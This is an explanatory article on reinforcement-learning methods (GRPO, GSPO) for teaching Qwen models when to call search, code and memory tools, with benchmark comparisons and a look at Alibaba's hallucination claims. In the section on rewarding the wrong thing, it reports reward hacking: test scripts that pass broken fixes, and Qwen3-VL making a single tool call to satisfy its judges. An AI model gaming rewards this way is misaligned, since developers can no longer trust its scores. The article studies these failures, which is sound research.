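A score alone doesn't tell the training software what to change. A reward of 0.6 is good on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The method used for Qwen3, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), solves this by having the model attempt the same question several times and comparing the attempts:

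advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model is asked who won a regional election last week and makes four attempts. It answers wrongly from memory in three of them, and in the other it searches and answers correctly. The correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

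Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. The search call becomes more likely because it was part of the successful attempt, although nobody marked it as a good decision. A pointless second search in the same attempt would become more likely too. Over thousands of questions, these accidental effects should partly cancel out, while habits that improve answers keep getting positive advantages.

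With right-or-wrong rewards, if k out of G attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)), so a rare success has a large effect. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on another reasoning model, describes using groups of 8 for general tool use and 16 for software tasks. A single success would have an advantage of about 2.65 in the smaller group and 3.87 in the larger one.

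When all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Developers therefore look for questions of intermediate difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested the model on their tasks before training and removed those that were too easy or too hard. For an earlier, text-only stage, the Qwen3 team used only 3,995 carefully chosen problems. Training on them for 170 steps raised the score of the team's largest model on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1.

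Because reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group, it can teach the model to search where its own knowledge runs out, which imitation can't. If the model already knows the capital of France, its attempts are right with or without a search, so searching gives no advantage. If it doesn't know last week's election result, only the attempts that search can succeed, except for lucky guesses. The comparison doesn't teach the model to stop searching for things it knows, though, because correct attempts score the same whether or not they search, so some developers add a penalty for extra calls.

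### What GSPO changes

In July 2025, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) presented GSPO, the Qwen team's replacement for GRPO. GSPO uses the same advantage formula but corrects differently for changes in the model during training.

Generating trajectories is slow, so developers usually split a large batch into parts and update the model after each part. These experiments used four parts. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the remaining trajectories. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a token's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, it counts 1.5 times as much.

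Zheng and colleagues argue that a single sampled token is too little evidence for such a correction. The ratios then mostly add noise, which accumulates over long responses and can ruin a model so badly that going back to an earlier version doesn't help. GSPO instead uses one ratio for the whole response:

s = (new probability of the response / old probability of the response)^(1/length)

GSPO weights every token in a response by the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a four-token response has ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, GRPO gives each token a different weight, while GSPO gives all four the fourth root of 1.08, or about 1.02.

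Both methods also use clipping, which stops a sample from affecting the update once its ratio moves past a set limit. GRPO drops individual tokens, while GSPO drops whole responses. Zheng and colleagues let the GSPO ratio fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. (The unrealistically short four-token response above would be far over the GSPO limit.) The GSPO limits apply to an average per token, so a long response can still change a lot in total. A response of 10,000 tokens at the upper limit has become 1.0004^10,000, or about 55 times, as likely as before.

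GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but still learned faster from the same amount of computation. The difference between the two methods matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, the "experts", for each token. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is almost certainly one of these, since it has over a trillion parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model of this type, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO worked only with Routing Replay, which forces the model to reuse its earlier choice of experts, but GSPO worked without it.

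GSPO's success is better established than the reason for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting by s and kept only the clipping of whole responses. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the learning curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit may come from discarding responses rather than from weighting them better.

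It is also unclear whether Alibaba used GSPO for the January model. The GSPO paper credits the method with improvements in "the latest Qwen3 models" of mid-2025. But *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, from December 2025, reports stable training with token-level corrections, clipping and Routing Replay. The Qwen team's February 2026 launch post for Qwen3.5 lists "rollout router replay" among its techniques, so the team was again using some form of replay soon after the January release.

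GSPO treats a whole trajectory as a single unit, even if it contains ten searches, which is a drawback for tool use. *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for not distinguishing between the segments of a response. Zheng and colleagues also describe GSPO-token, a variant for conversations with several turns in which each token can have its own advantage. A developer could use it to reward a trajectory for its right answer while discouraging a pointless search within it, but would first need a reliable way to identify pointless searches.

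### Leaving out what the tool wrote

A trajectory contains text from both the model and its tools. Developers usually mask the tool text, so the model can read it but isn't trained to produce it. In the documented request for 123 to the power of 21, the model wrote 263 tokens and the server added about 59. If this had been a training attempt with masking, the update would have been based only on the model's 263 tokens, with the server's tokens serving as context.

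Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write the search results itself, and training on a failed attempt would make it less likely to write results that may have been accurate. At worst, the model might learn to make up search results instead of waiting for real ones.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, measured the effect of masking on a small Qwen2.5 model they were training to search. Across seven sets of questions, the model answered an average of 43.1% correctly with the mask and 34.3% without it, and it did better with the mask on every set. Feng and colleagues also masked the output of their code interpreter.

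Qwen doesn't always exclude tool output from training during imitation. Chen and colleagues kept it in when they trained on their 500,000 trajectories, so that the model would also learn how software responds to commands. This is less risky than in reinforcement learning, because all the trajectories were successful and no score was used to make the text more or less likely.

### Three studies of learned tool use

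*Search-R1* shows that a model can learn to search with very little guidance. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a search tool that returned three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The instructions explained how to call the tool, but the models had no example trajectories to imitate. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

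On average across the seven sets of questions, the 7B model answered 18.1% correctly from memory and 30.4% when software ran one search and placed the results before the question. Reinforcement learning brought it to 27.6% without search and 43.1% with search, so the combination did better than either alone. Five of the seven sets contributed nothing to the training data, so the model had not just adapted to one type of question. The 3B model gained less, reaching 33.6% at best, compared with 27.0% for the single search.

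These results suggest that Alibaba's first stage is useful but not strictly necessary. *ReSearch* (2025) also taught models to search without examples of reasoning. In *Search-R1*, models with general training in following instructions learned faster than base models, but both ended with similar training rewards.

*ReTool* allows a direct comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives average scores on two mathematics competitions.

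| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | not given |
| Imitation of examples with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

After the imitation stage, the second stage added 26.1 points on the 2024 competition, or about eight of its 30 problems, and 14.8 points on the 2025 one. It took 400 training steps, while the version without code took more than 1,000. Responses became 40% shorter because the model replaced long written calculations with programs.

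By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code. A model that runs code on almost every problem isn't very selective, though Feng and colleagues call this adaptive tool use. Running code this often may well be the best policy for competition mathematics, but it's unclear how the same training would work on everyday questions, most of which don't need a program.

Both studies mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares each attempt with a second model's estimate of how well it should do, rather than with a group of other attempts. Jin and colleagues also tried GRPO, a group-based method. It learned faster, but its reward eventually collapsed, the instability that GSPO is meant to prevent. On the final test, GRPO scored lower than PPO with the 7B base model (35.0% against 43.1%) and slightly higher with the instruction-trained version (39.6%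 against 38.5%).

*SWE-Universe* is the only one of the three that involves Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Chen and colleagues turned 807,693 code changes from GitHub into practice environments, each with a bug to fix and a script that tests the fix. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, giving it up to 200 turns per attempt and a reward that depended only on whether its fix passed the test. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

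They then applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the same score as in Alibaba's January table. They don't give its score before this training, so the gain is unknown. The work concerns an agent that repairs software, not the search, memory and hosted code interpreter of Qwen Chat. But it confirms that the January model learned some of its tool use by acting in real software environments, with a pass-or-fail rule as the reward.

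### Rewarding the wrong thing

A rule is hard to fool if it checks what the developer cares about, but many requests, such as a request for holiday ideas, have no answer to check. Rules can also be too strict. An exact-match rule rejects "USA" when the reference answer is "United States", which is one reason the Qwen3 team also used a judge that was given a reference answer.

The tests that determine the reward can also be faulty. Chen and colleagues had a model write the test scripts for their environments. A script should run the program and pass only when the bug is gone, but some just searched the source code for words that the correct fix would contain, so a fix that didn't work could earn the full reward. The team added a detector that rejects such scripts while the model is writing them. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scripts in a comparison, it appeared to succeed in 85.0% of cases,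 but only 77.8% when scripts that used this shortcut were excluded. Some tests in the finished collection still don't match the task description.

Judge models can score answers to open questions, but a model trained on those scores will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained small Qwen models to write research plans, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. Over-optimization, in which the judge's scores keep rising but the work no longer improves, limited the amount of useful training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the same problem in judges that score responses against a list of criteria.

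When the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL to use tools, one judge scored whether the final answer was correct, and another scored whether the model had interpreted the tool's feedback properly and reasoned coherently. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, early models gamed these rewards by making exactly one tool call, whatever the task, because that was enough to satisfy both judges. The team then added a reward for making about as many calls as an expert had estimated the task would need. This should stop models from making a single call just to earn the reward, but the estimate doesn't account for what a particular model needs, so it could still reward unnecessary calls.

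Made-up citations show how each type of feedback can fail. Suppose the model answers a factual question correctly from memory and cites a source that doesn't exist. A rule that checks only the answer would give the response full marks, and a judge with a reference answer probably would too. A judge without a reference answer may prefer this response to one with no source, because it looks better researched. Software could check that every cited address appeared in the search results, but a person or a model would still have to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

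Needless tool calls pass grading in a similar way. A rule or judge that checks only the answer can't detect them, and a judge that reads the whole trajectory may mistake them for thoroughness.

The group formula can greatly amplify a judge's small biases. If a judge gives 0.9 to an answer with a made-up citation and 0.7 to each of three honest answers, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The advantages are then +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the election example. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so in this group a slight preference for impressive sources affects the model as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

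Alibaba combined rules and judges, which is a reasonable response to these weaknesses. *Where and What to Reward?* compared training with checkable answers, with a judging model, and with mixtures of the two. It found that gains on checkable tasks behaved very differently from gains on open-ended ones, so one type of feedback can't simply replace the other. Of the three tools in Qwen Chat, memory probably depends most on judges, since there is often no single correct way to use a fact about someone.

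### Qwen3.5 and the move to more environments

In the launch post for Qwen3.5, released three weeks later, the Qwen team attributed most of the gains from post-training, the training that follows the initial text prediction, to expanding "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The team said it focused on making the environments harder and more general instead of targeting particular benchmarks.

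It illustrates the result with five tests of tool use and planning:

| | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| VITA-Bench | 40.9 | 49.7 |
| DeepPlanning | 28.7 | 34.3 |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| MCP-Mark | 33.5 | 46.1 |

The team also says that the two models were about equal before post-training, even though Qwen3.5 has less than half as many parameters. If so, post-training probably explains most of the difference in these scores, and more varied reinforcement learning is the most likely cause. But the models differ in other ways, including their architecture and Qwen3.5's training on images.

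The January model's skill at repairing software apparently didn't transfer well to the related work of completing tasks through a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, which closely resembles its *SWE-Universe* training, it scores 75.3, almost the same as Qwen3.5's 76.4. On Terminal Bench 2, which tests command-line tasks, it scores 22.5, compared with 52.5 for Qwen3.5.

Training in many environments is slow because one attempt may finish in seconds while another makes dozens of tool calls. Alibaba's system for Qwen3.5 is asynchronous, so the model can keep producing attempts while it is being updated. Some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. GRPO and GSPO correct for this mismatch, and the system limits how outdated the attempts can be. Alibaba reports that its improvements made training three to five times as fast.

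Qwen's model card describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", while the launch post says only that the system can accommodate environments on that scale. Neither gives the number the team used. The number may also matter less than it seems. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) filtered an existing collection of command-line environments for quality, kept about 30% of them, and trained three small Qwen3.5 models and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on that subset. On two benchmarks, the models' average gains from reinforcement learning were 106% and 30% larger than with the full collection.

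## Choosing a tool, and knowing when none is needed

When tools are available, Qwen3-Max-Thinking has to decide for each question whether to call one. Calling a tool every time would be slow and expensive, but without tools the model would be limited to what it learned in training.

### When a call is worth making

A call is worth making when

value of a right answer × (chance of being right with the tool − chance without it) > cost of the call.

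Suppose a right answer is worth $0.10 and a search costs $0.01. If searching raises the chance of being right from 0.40 to 0.80, the gain is $0.10 × 0.40 = $0.04, so the model should search. If searching raises the chance from 0.98 to 0.99, the gain is only $0.001, so the model should answer without searching. At these prices, a search must raise the chance of being right by at least ten percentage points to cover its cost. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition formally.

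The value also has to include any harm from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer about a medicine does $1 of damage, a right answer is worth $1.10 more than a wrong one. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.98 to 0.99 is then worth $0.011, just enough to justify the search.

The choice is hard because the model has to estimate how likely it is to be right from memory, and how much a tool would help, before it sees any result. If it underestimates its own knowledge, it runs searches that change nothing, and if it overestimates its knowledge, it gives a wrong answer that a search would have corrected and that the user may have no reason to doubt.

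These mistakes aren't equally costly. In the example, not searching when memory is poor loses $0.03 after the fee, while searching when memory is good wastes $0.009. A model unsure whether its memory is good should therefore search when the estimated chance that it is poor exceeds about 23%. This makes some needless calls reasonable, so a low call rate doesn't by itself show good judgement.

### What a call costs

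The $0.01 in the example is what Alibaba Cloud charged per search in its international deployment, according to its March 2026 documentation ($10 per 1,000 searches). In mainland China and in the region it calls Global, the price was about $0.57 per 1,000. Page reading and code execution were temporarily free.

Every call also adds tokens. At the launch price of $1.20 per million input tokens listed by Artificial Analysis, the 2,004 input tokens of the share-price example cost about $0.0024, about four times the mainland search fee. The price per token doubles when the input passes 32,000 tokens and rises again at 128,000, so a call late in a long research task can cost much more than the same call at the start.

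The search fee is about 17 times higher internationally than in mainland China, but the model is the same. Going by the fee alone, the search that gains $0.001 would be worth making in mainland China but not internationally. Alibaba doesn't describe any way for the model to account for the local price, so whatever trade-off it learned in training presumably applies everywhere.

Tool calls also take time, which may matter more than a cent to someone waiting for an answer. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) reports an average latency of 6 minutes and 11 seconds in its tests. Much of that time is probably spent reasoning, so the figure doesn't show how much delay a tool call adds.

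In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, the model makes a tool call it probably didn't need. With all three built-in tools enabled, the user asks, "What is 12 to the power of 3?" The model runs code once and answers 1,728. It also writes out the working, 12 × 12 = 144 and 144 × 12 = 1,728, which is easy to do without Python.

The request used 1,355 tokens, 1,160 of them input, and would have cost about $0.0026 at launch prices. Skipping the code would have saved roughly 660 input tokens, or $0.0008, and a few output tokens. The other 500 or so input tokens were the tool descriptions and the question, which were needed either way. If a right answer is worth $0.10, running the code was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by at least 0.8 percentage points. It probably didn't, because a model that scores 98.0 on a round of the HMMT mathematics competition is presumably right about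 12³ more than 99.2% of the time without code.

The waste is tiny, and one sample doesn't show how often it happens. Alibaba also chose this example for a page about the code interpreter, where an answer without code would have been of little use.

### Too many calls and too few

Needless calls are common in other models. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define a tool overuse rate:

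overuse rate = α × β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model can answer without tools, and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80% of the questions unaided and calls a tool on half of those, its overuse rate is 40%. Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate was over 50% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

Qian and colleagues also chose 50 of these problems, none of which needs tools, and gave them to two agent systems built on GPT models. They told the systems to use tools only when necessary, but one of them, XAgent, still used its file system 35 times and Python 7 times. The needless steps made the systems about ten times slower than GPT alone.

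Models can also fail to call a tool when it would help. Zeng and colleagues had models answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools to get a good estimate of their chance of being right from memory. They then gave the models a Python interpreter and counted the calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it had got right more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on problems it had got right less than 20% of the time. Under the rule, it would do roughly the reverse, at least where Python can help.

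The exact number of calls is less certain than the pattern. In a separate test on easy GSM8K problems, the same paper reports an average of only 0.56 calls for Qwen3-8B.

That separate test also appears to show that tools make models worse at easy problems. Gemini 3's accuracy on them fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had Python. Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues classed a problem as easy if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools, then used the same attempts as the baseline. Lucky attempts therefore raise the baseline but not the score with tools. In the larger experiment, which has less of this problem, Qwen3-8B also did worse with tools on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without them. For some questions, then, the gain in the decision rule is negative, and a call isn't worth making even if it is free.

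*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) also describes models making too many and too few tool calls, and adds that models overthink after they receive a result.

Telling a model to use fewer tools is a crude way to prevent unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 test environments with easy, medium and hard tasks. Some tasks require large calculations, some require facts the model may not know, and others require tracing a long procedure without error. By default, the models called tools too often. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

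When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, it made fewer calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For each call saved per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks, but accuracy on hard tasks still dropped. A developer who wants Qwen3-Max-Thinking to search less because of the fee could have the same problem.

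Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, whether it would fail without a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. When software used this prediction to write the opening sentence of the reply, such as one stating that no tool was needed, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

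The paper interprets this as models knowing when they need a tool but failing to act on it. The classifier may instead be detecting signs of a hard task, such as very long numbers. It also works well within each difficulty level, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since each level combines very different tasks. Either way, the models seem to contain the information needed for a better decision. Only Alibaba could try the method on Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

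Sometimes a model should ask the user for a missing detail or admit that it can't help, instead of calling a tool or answering directly. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) have a model choose among these four responses to 3,652 questions. Nobody can answer the questions without a tool, because they ask for things like live information or the contents of a database, so a direct answer is always a hallucination.

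Qwen2.5-72B chose correctly 49.2% of the time, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter version. When the researchers provided no tools, it still chose to call one in 23% of cases. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad choices raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 70.0%. The training and test questions came from the same generating process, so some of this gain may not carry over to real requests. But the trained model also improved from 36.3% to 78.1% on a separate test of whether models leave irrelevant tools alone.

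### Putting a price on each call

Zeng and colleagues point out that if training rewards only right answers, a tool call is justified even if it raises the chance of a right answer by just one in ten thousand. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way to solve mathematics problems with Python, its average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

They then continued training, deducting 0.05 for each call in a right answer. Across three sets of problems, the average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32B model, while average accuracy changed by only about one point. However, the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 40.0 to 35.8, so it may have stopped making some useful calls on hard problems.

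The group formula magnifies a deduction as small as 0.05 from a reward of 1, just as it magnifies a judge's small biases. If all four attempts at an easy question are right, and three make one tool call while the fourth makes none, the fourth gets the same advantage as a lone right answer among three wrong ones. When only one attempt at a hard question succeeds, the deduction has no effect on the advantages, provided the failed attempts all score the same. A flat deduction therefore already acts most strongly on questions the model finds easy.

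It can still discourage useful calls. If one attempt at a hard question guesses right without a tool and several others search and get it right, the guess earns the highest reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, try to prevent this by making the deduction depend on difficulty. They generate 16 attempts per question, at least two of them without tools, and calculate

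adjusted reward = original reward × [d + (1 − d) × ε],

where d is the share of attempts that failed. The factor ε is 1 for an attempt that uses no more calls than the most economical right attempt, and shrinks with each extra call. Take an attempt with enough extra calls to make ε equal to 0.6. If 15 of the 16 attempts are right, it keeps about 63% of its reward. If only two are right, it keeps 95%.

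With this method, two Qwen2.5 models made 18% fewer calls on average than with ordinary group-based training, and their scores rose. But the reduction differed between tools. The 7B model made fewer calls per factual question (2.08 instead of 2.87) but slightly more per mathematics problem (0.99 instead of 0.96). On GSM8K, where the original model was right 90.2% of the time without any tool, the trained model still called a tool about once per problem. It seems to have learned to search fewer times per question rather than to recognise when it needs no tool.

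Other designs apply the deduction differently. *AutoTIR* (2025) penalises incorrect tool use, and *Beacon* (2026) gives less credit for a right answer reached with code than for one reached without it, unless every attempt without code failed. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises the model only when it exceeds the reference number of calls by more than half, so a task that should take four calls can take six without penalty. The paper argues that a stricter limit would punish legitimate exploration on complex tasks.

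*OTC* (2025) combines correctness and the number of tool calls in one reward. Its later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, reports up to 68.3% fewer calls with comparable accuracy, and up to 215.4% higher "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can rise even when the model gets fewer answers right. For example, a model that goes from 80 right answers with 100 calls to 70 right answers with 20 calls raises its productivity from 0.8 to 3.5.

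*AdaTIR* (2026) disputes the claim about accuracy. In its comparison, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and allowed one call per problem, OTC's accuracy fell by as much as 14.2%. AdaTIR's difficulty-based deduction removed 44.4% of calls on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The evidence for this improvement is weak, because 6.6 points is only about two of the competition's 30 problems and the researchers were testing a rival method against their own.

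A model can also learn to call tools for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with search and Python available. In some training runs, they added a meaningless web-index tag to every factual question. When they then put the same tag on GSM8K problems, where searching is pointless, the share of problems on which the agent searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so grading only the answers would hardly have revealed the habit. Similar tags suggesting code had little effect on the use of Python, perhaps because the agent hadn't learned to use Python well.

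Yang and colleagues largely eliminated unnecessary tool calls by having another model judge each call and deducting 0.5 for each one it found unnecessary. The judge assessed whether a competent model would need the tool, not whether this particular agent did. The two standards give the same result for a search on a grade-school mathematics problem, but may differ for a search for an obscure fact.

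*SMART* has the same limitation. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o break questions into steps, mark which steps needed a tool and justify each decision. Models fine-tuned on these examples used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better, but GPT-4o's judgement of what needs a tool may not match what a smaller model knows.

Alibaba hasn't said whether it penalized tool calls when training Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The reward for Qwen3-VL compares the number of calls with an expert estimate of how many are needed, so it can discourage the model from making too many or too few.

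### Tests with other tools

Developers can also give the model their own tools, and several benchmarks test how well it chooses and combines tools. BFCL-V4 mainly tests whether it calls the right function with the right arguments. In Tau²-Bench, the model handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. VITA-Bench covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel, and DeepPlanning tests long plans with many constraints. Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark require many steps in real software.

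Qwen published these scores in February:

| | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Tau²-Bench | 84.6 | 87.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 | 77.0 |
| VITA-Bench | 40.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 41.9 |
| DeepPlanning | 28.7 | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 14.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 27.8 |
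| MCP-Mark | 33.5 | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 29.5 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes third on DeepPlanning, last on Tool Decathlon and fourth on the other benchmarks. It is reasonably good at picking a function, but much worse at keeping a long task on track. Its weak results on long web searches fit the same pattern.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's Tau²-Bench score rose from 82.1 in Alibaba Cloud's January table to 84.6 in February, most likely because the test changed. For the February table, Qwen applied corrections to the airline part of the benchmark that Anthropic had proposed in its Claude Opus 4.5 documentation. GPT-5.2 gained more than Qwen3-Max-Thinking and moved ahead of it, rising from 80.9 to 87.1, and Claude rose from 85.7 to 91.6. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's scores on BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench and DeepPlanning stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro's Tau²-Bench score also stayed at 85.4, which is a little odd if Qwen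 retested every model.

Artificial Analysis independently tested the model on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic office tasks such as preparing presentations. The January version earned an Elo rating of 1170, up from 958 for the preview. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gap means the January version would win about 77% of direct comparisons with the preview. It would win only about 30% against Kimi K2.5, which scored 1316.

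Vals AI found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking showed a 10% improvement over the earlier Qwen3-Max on its Finance Agent benchmark, but did worse on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vals AI capped output at 32,000 tokens, well below the 81,920 that Alibaba allows for reasoning alone, which may have cut some attempts short.

None of these tests directly measures adaptive tool use in Qwen Chat, because they supply their own tools. Artificial Analysis, for example, provides a command line and web browsing through its own software. According to Alibaba's documentation, its code interpreter can't run in the same request as function calling. The model also has far fewer tools to choose from in Qwen Chat than in Tool Decathlon, so a low Tool Decathlon score doesn't mean that it chooses badly between search and Python.

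Most tasks in these benchmarks can't be done without tools, so the benchmarks test which tool the model calls and in what order, but rarely whether it should have called one. BFCL is a partial exception because it includes questions for which none of the available tools are relevant.

### Measuring the call rate

An outsider could measure call rates directly through Model Studio. The Responses API returns a count for each built-in tool alongside the token count, in a field called `x_tools`. DashScope returns similar counts under `plugins`. A useful test would need questions ranging from common knowledge to recent or obscure facts, and from small sums to long calculations. It could have three stages:

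1. Send each question ten times with thinking on and no tools. The share of right answers estimates the chance without a tool.
2. Send it ten more times with only the relevant tool listed and `tool_choice` set to "required". This estimates the chance with the tool.
3. Send it ten times with all three tools available and the choice left to the model, and record the counts.

The first two stages show which questions justify a call under the decision rule. For questions that don't justify a call, the over-calling rate is the share of third-stage requests that include one. For questions that do, the under-calling rate is the share of third-stage requests without one.

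For 200 questions that need search, the second and third stages would take 4,000 requests, or $40 in international search fees if each request searched once. A tester could check for the behavior that Yang and colleagues found by repeating the third stage with an irrelevant phrase added, such as a citation tag on an arithmetic problem, and seeing whether the search count rises.

The results would apply to Model Studio, where the tool descriptions may differ from those in Qwen Chat, and they wouldn't cover memory. Only Alibaba can count how often the model uses memory in Qwen Chat, or how often it fails to when it should.

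## Did tool use reduce hallucination?

Alibaba says that the search and memory tools reduce how often Qwen3-Max-Thinking makes false statements. The model can still make them even if it calls its tools at the right moments.

### The claim and its retellings

The launch post on Alibaba Cloud says that search and memory "effectively mitigate hallucinations", but it doesn't say this about the code interpreter. It gives no figures for the reduction, so the claim could mean that wrong answers fell from 40% to 35% or from 40% to 4%.

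Some press reports broadened or strengthened the claim. VentureBeat listed search, memory and the code interpreter, then wrote that "this combination" mitigates hallucinations. 量子位 limited the claim to search and memory, but changed "we observe" to "experiments show" (实验表明) without citing an experiment.

VentureBeat's explanation is that the model can base its reasoning on external data instead of relying only on its weights. That is a good reason to expect search to help, but a calculation in Python brings in no outside facts. The interpreter can prevent arithmetic errors, but in Alibaba's own example with the miscounted digits, a false statement still appears next to a correct result.

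### What tools can correct and what they can add

The simplest way a tool can help is by supplying a missing fact. If a model's training data doesn't include the winner of last week's election, the model can look it up instead of guessing.

Correcting false information learned in training is harder. If a company's head has left since the model was trained, the model has to search even when it has high confidence in the old answer, and then use the page's answer instead. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* tended to search for the answers they already had, which makes such corrections less likely.

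Tool use can also reduce hallucination without producing more correct answers, because a failed search can lead the model to respond that it has no answer. If three searches find no trace of a supposed court ruling, the model can report that.

Memory can reduce hallucination only for facts about the user. It can stop the model from inventing a dietary restriction, but it contains nothing about elections or court rulings. It can't improve accuracy on general questions, and it can reduce it, since stored preferences can distort factual answers.

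Tools can also introduce new errors. The model can misread a source, cite a page that doesn't support its claim, or invent a tool call or its result. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests of six search-equipped models on questions about BBC News reports, and explains that a mistaken name in the question makes it difficult to answer correctly. A wrong answer is also more likely when a retrieved document lacks the necessary facts.

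Alibaba doesn't define hallucination, and whether all of these errors count depends on the definition. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a statement that neither the model's training nor the documents in front of it support. By that definition, a model that accurately repeats a false web page hasn't hallucinated, though the user is still misinformed. Search could therefore reduce hallucination in this sense by more than it reduces false statements.

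### What the model gets wrong without tools

The closest independent evidence about this model is its score of −34 on the AA-Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis published three days after launch. Kimi K2.5 scored −11, DeepSeek V3.2 −23 and MiniMax-M2.1 −30.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short questions that an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model gets no tools or documents and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

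The index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Partly right answers and refusals count as zero in the numerator. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 64 wrong and declines 6 scores 30 − 64 = −34. A model that gets 10 right, gets 44 wrong and declines 46 also scores −34.

Artificial Analysis didn't include this breakdown in its launch analysis, but the formula limits the possible values. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 34 percentage points, and together they can't exceed 100%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking therefore got at most 33% of the questions right and between 34% and 67% wrong, even though it was told to answer only when confident.

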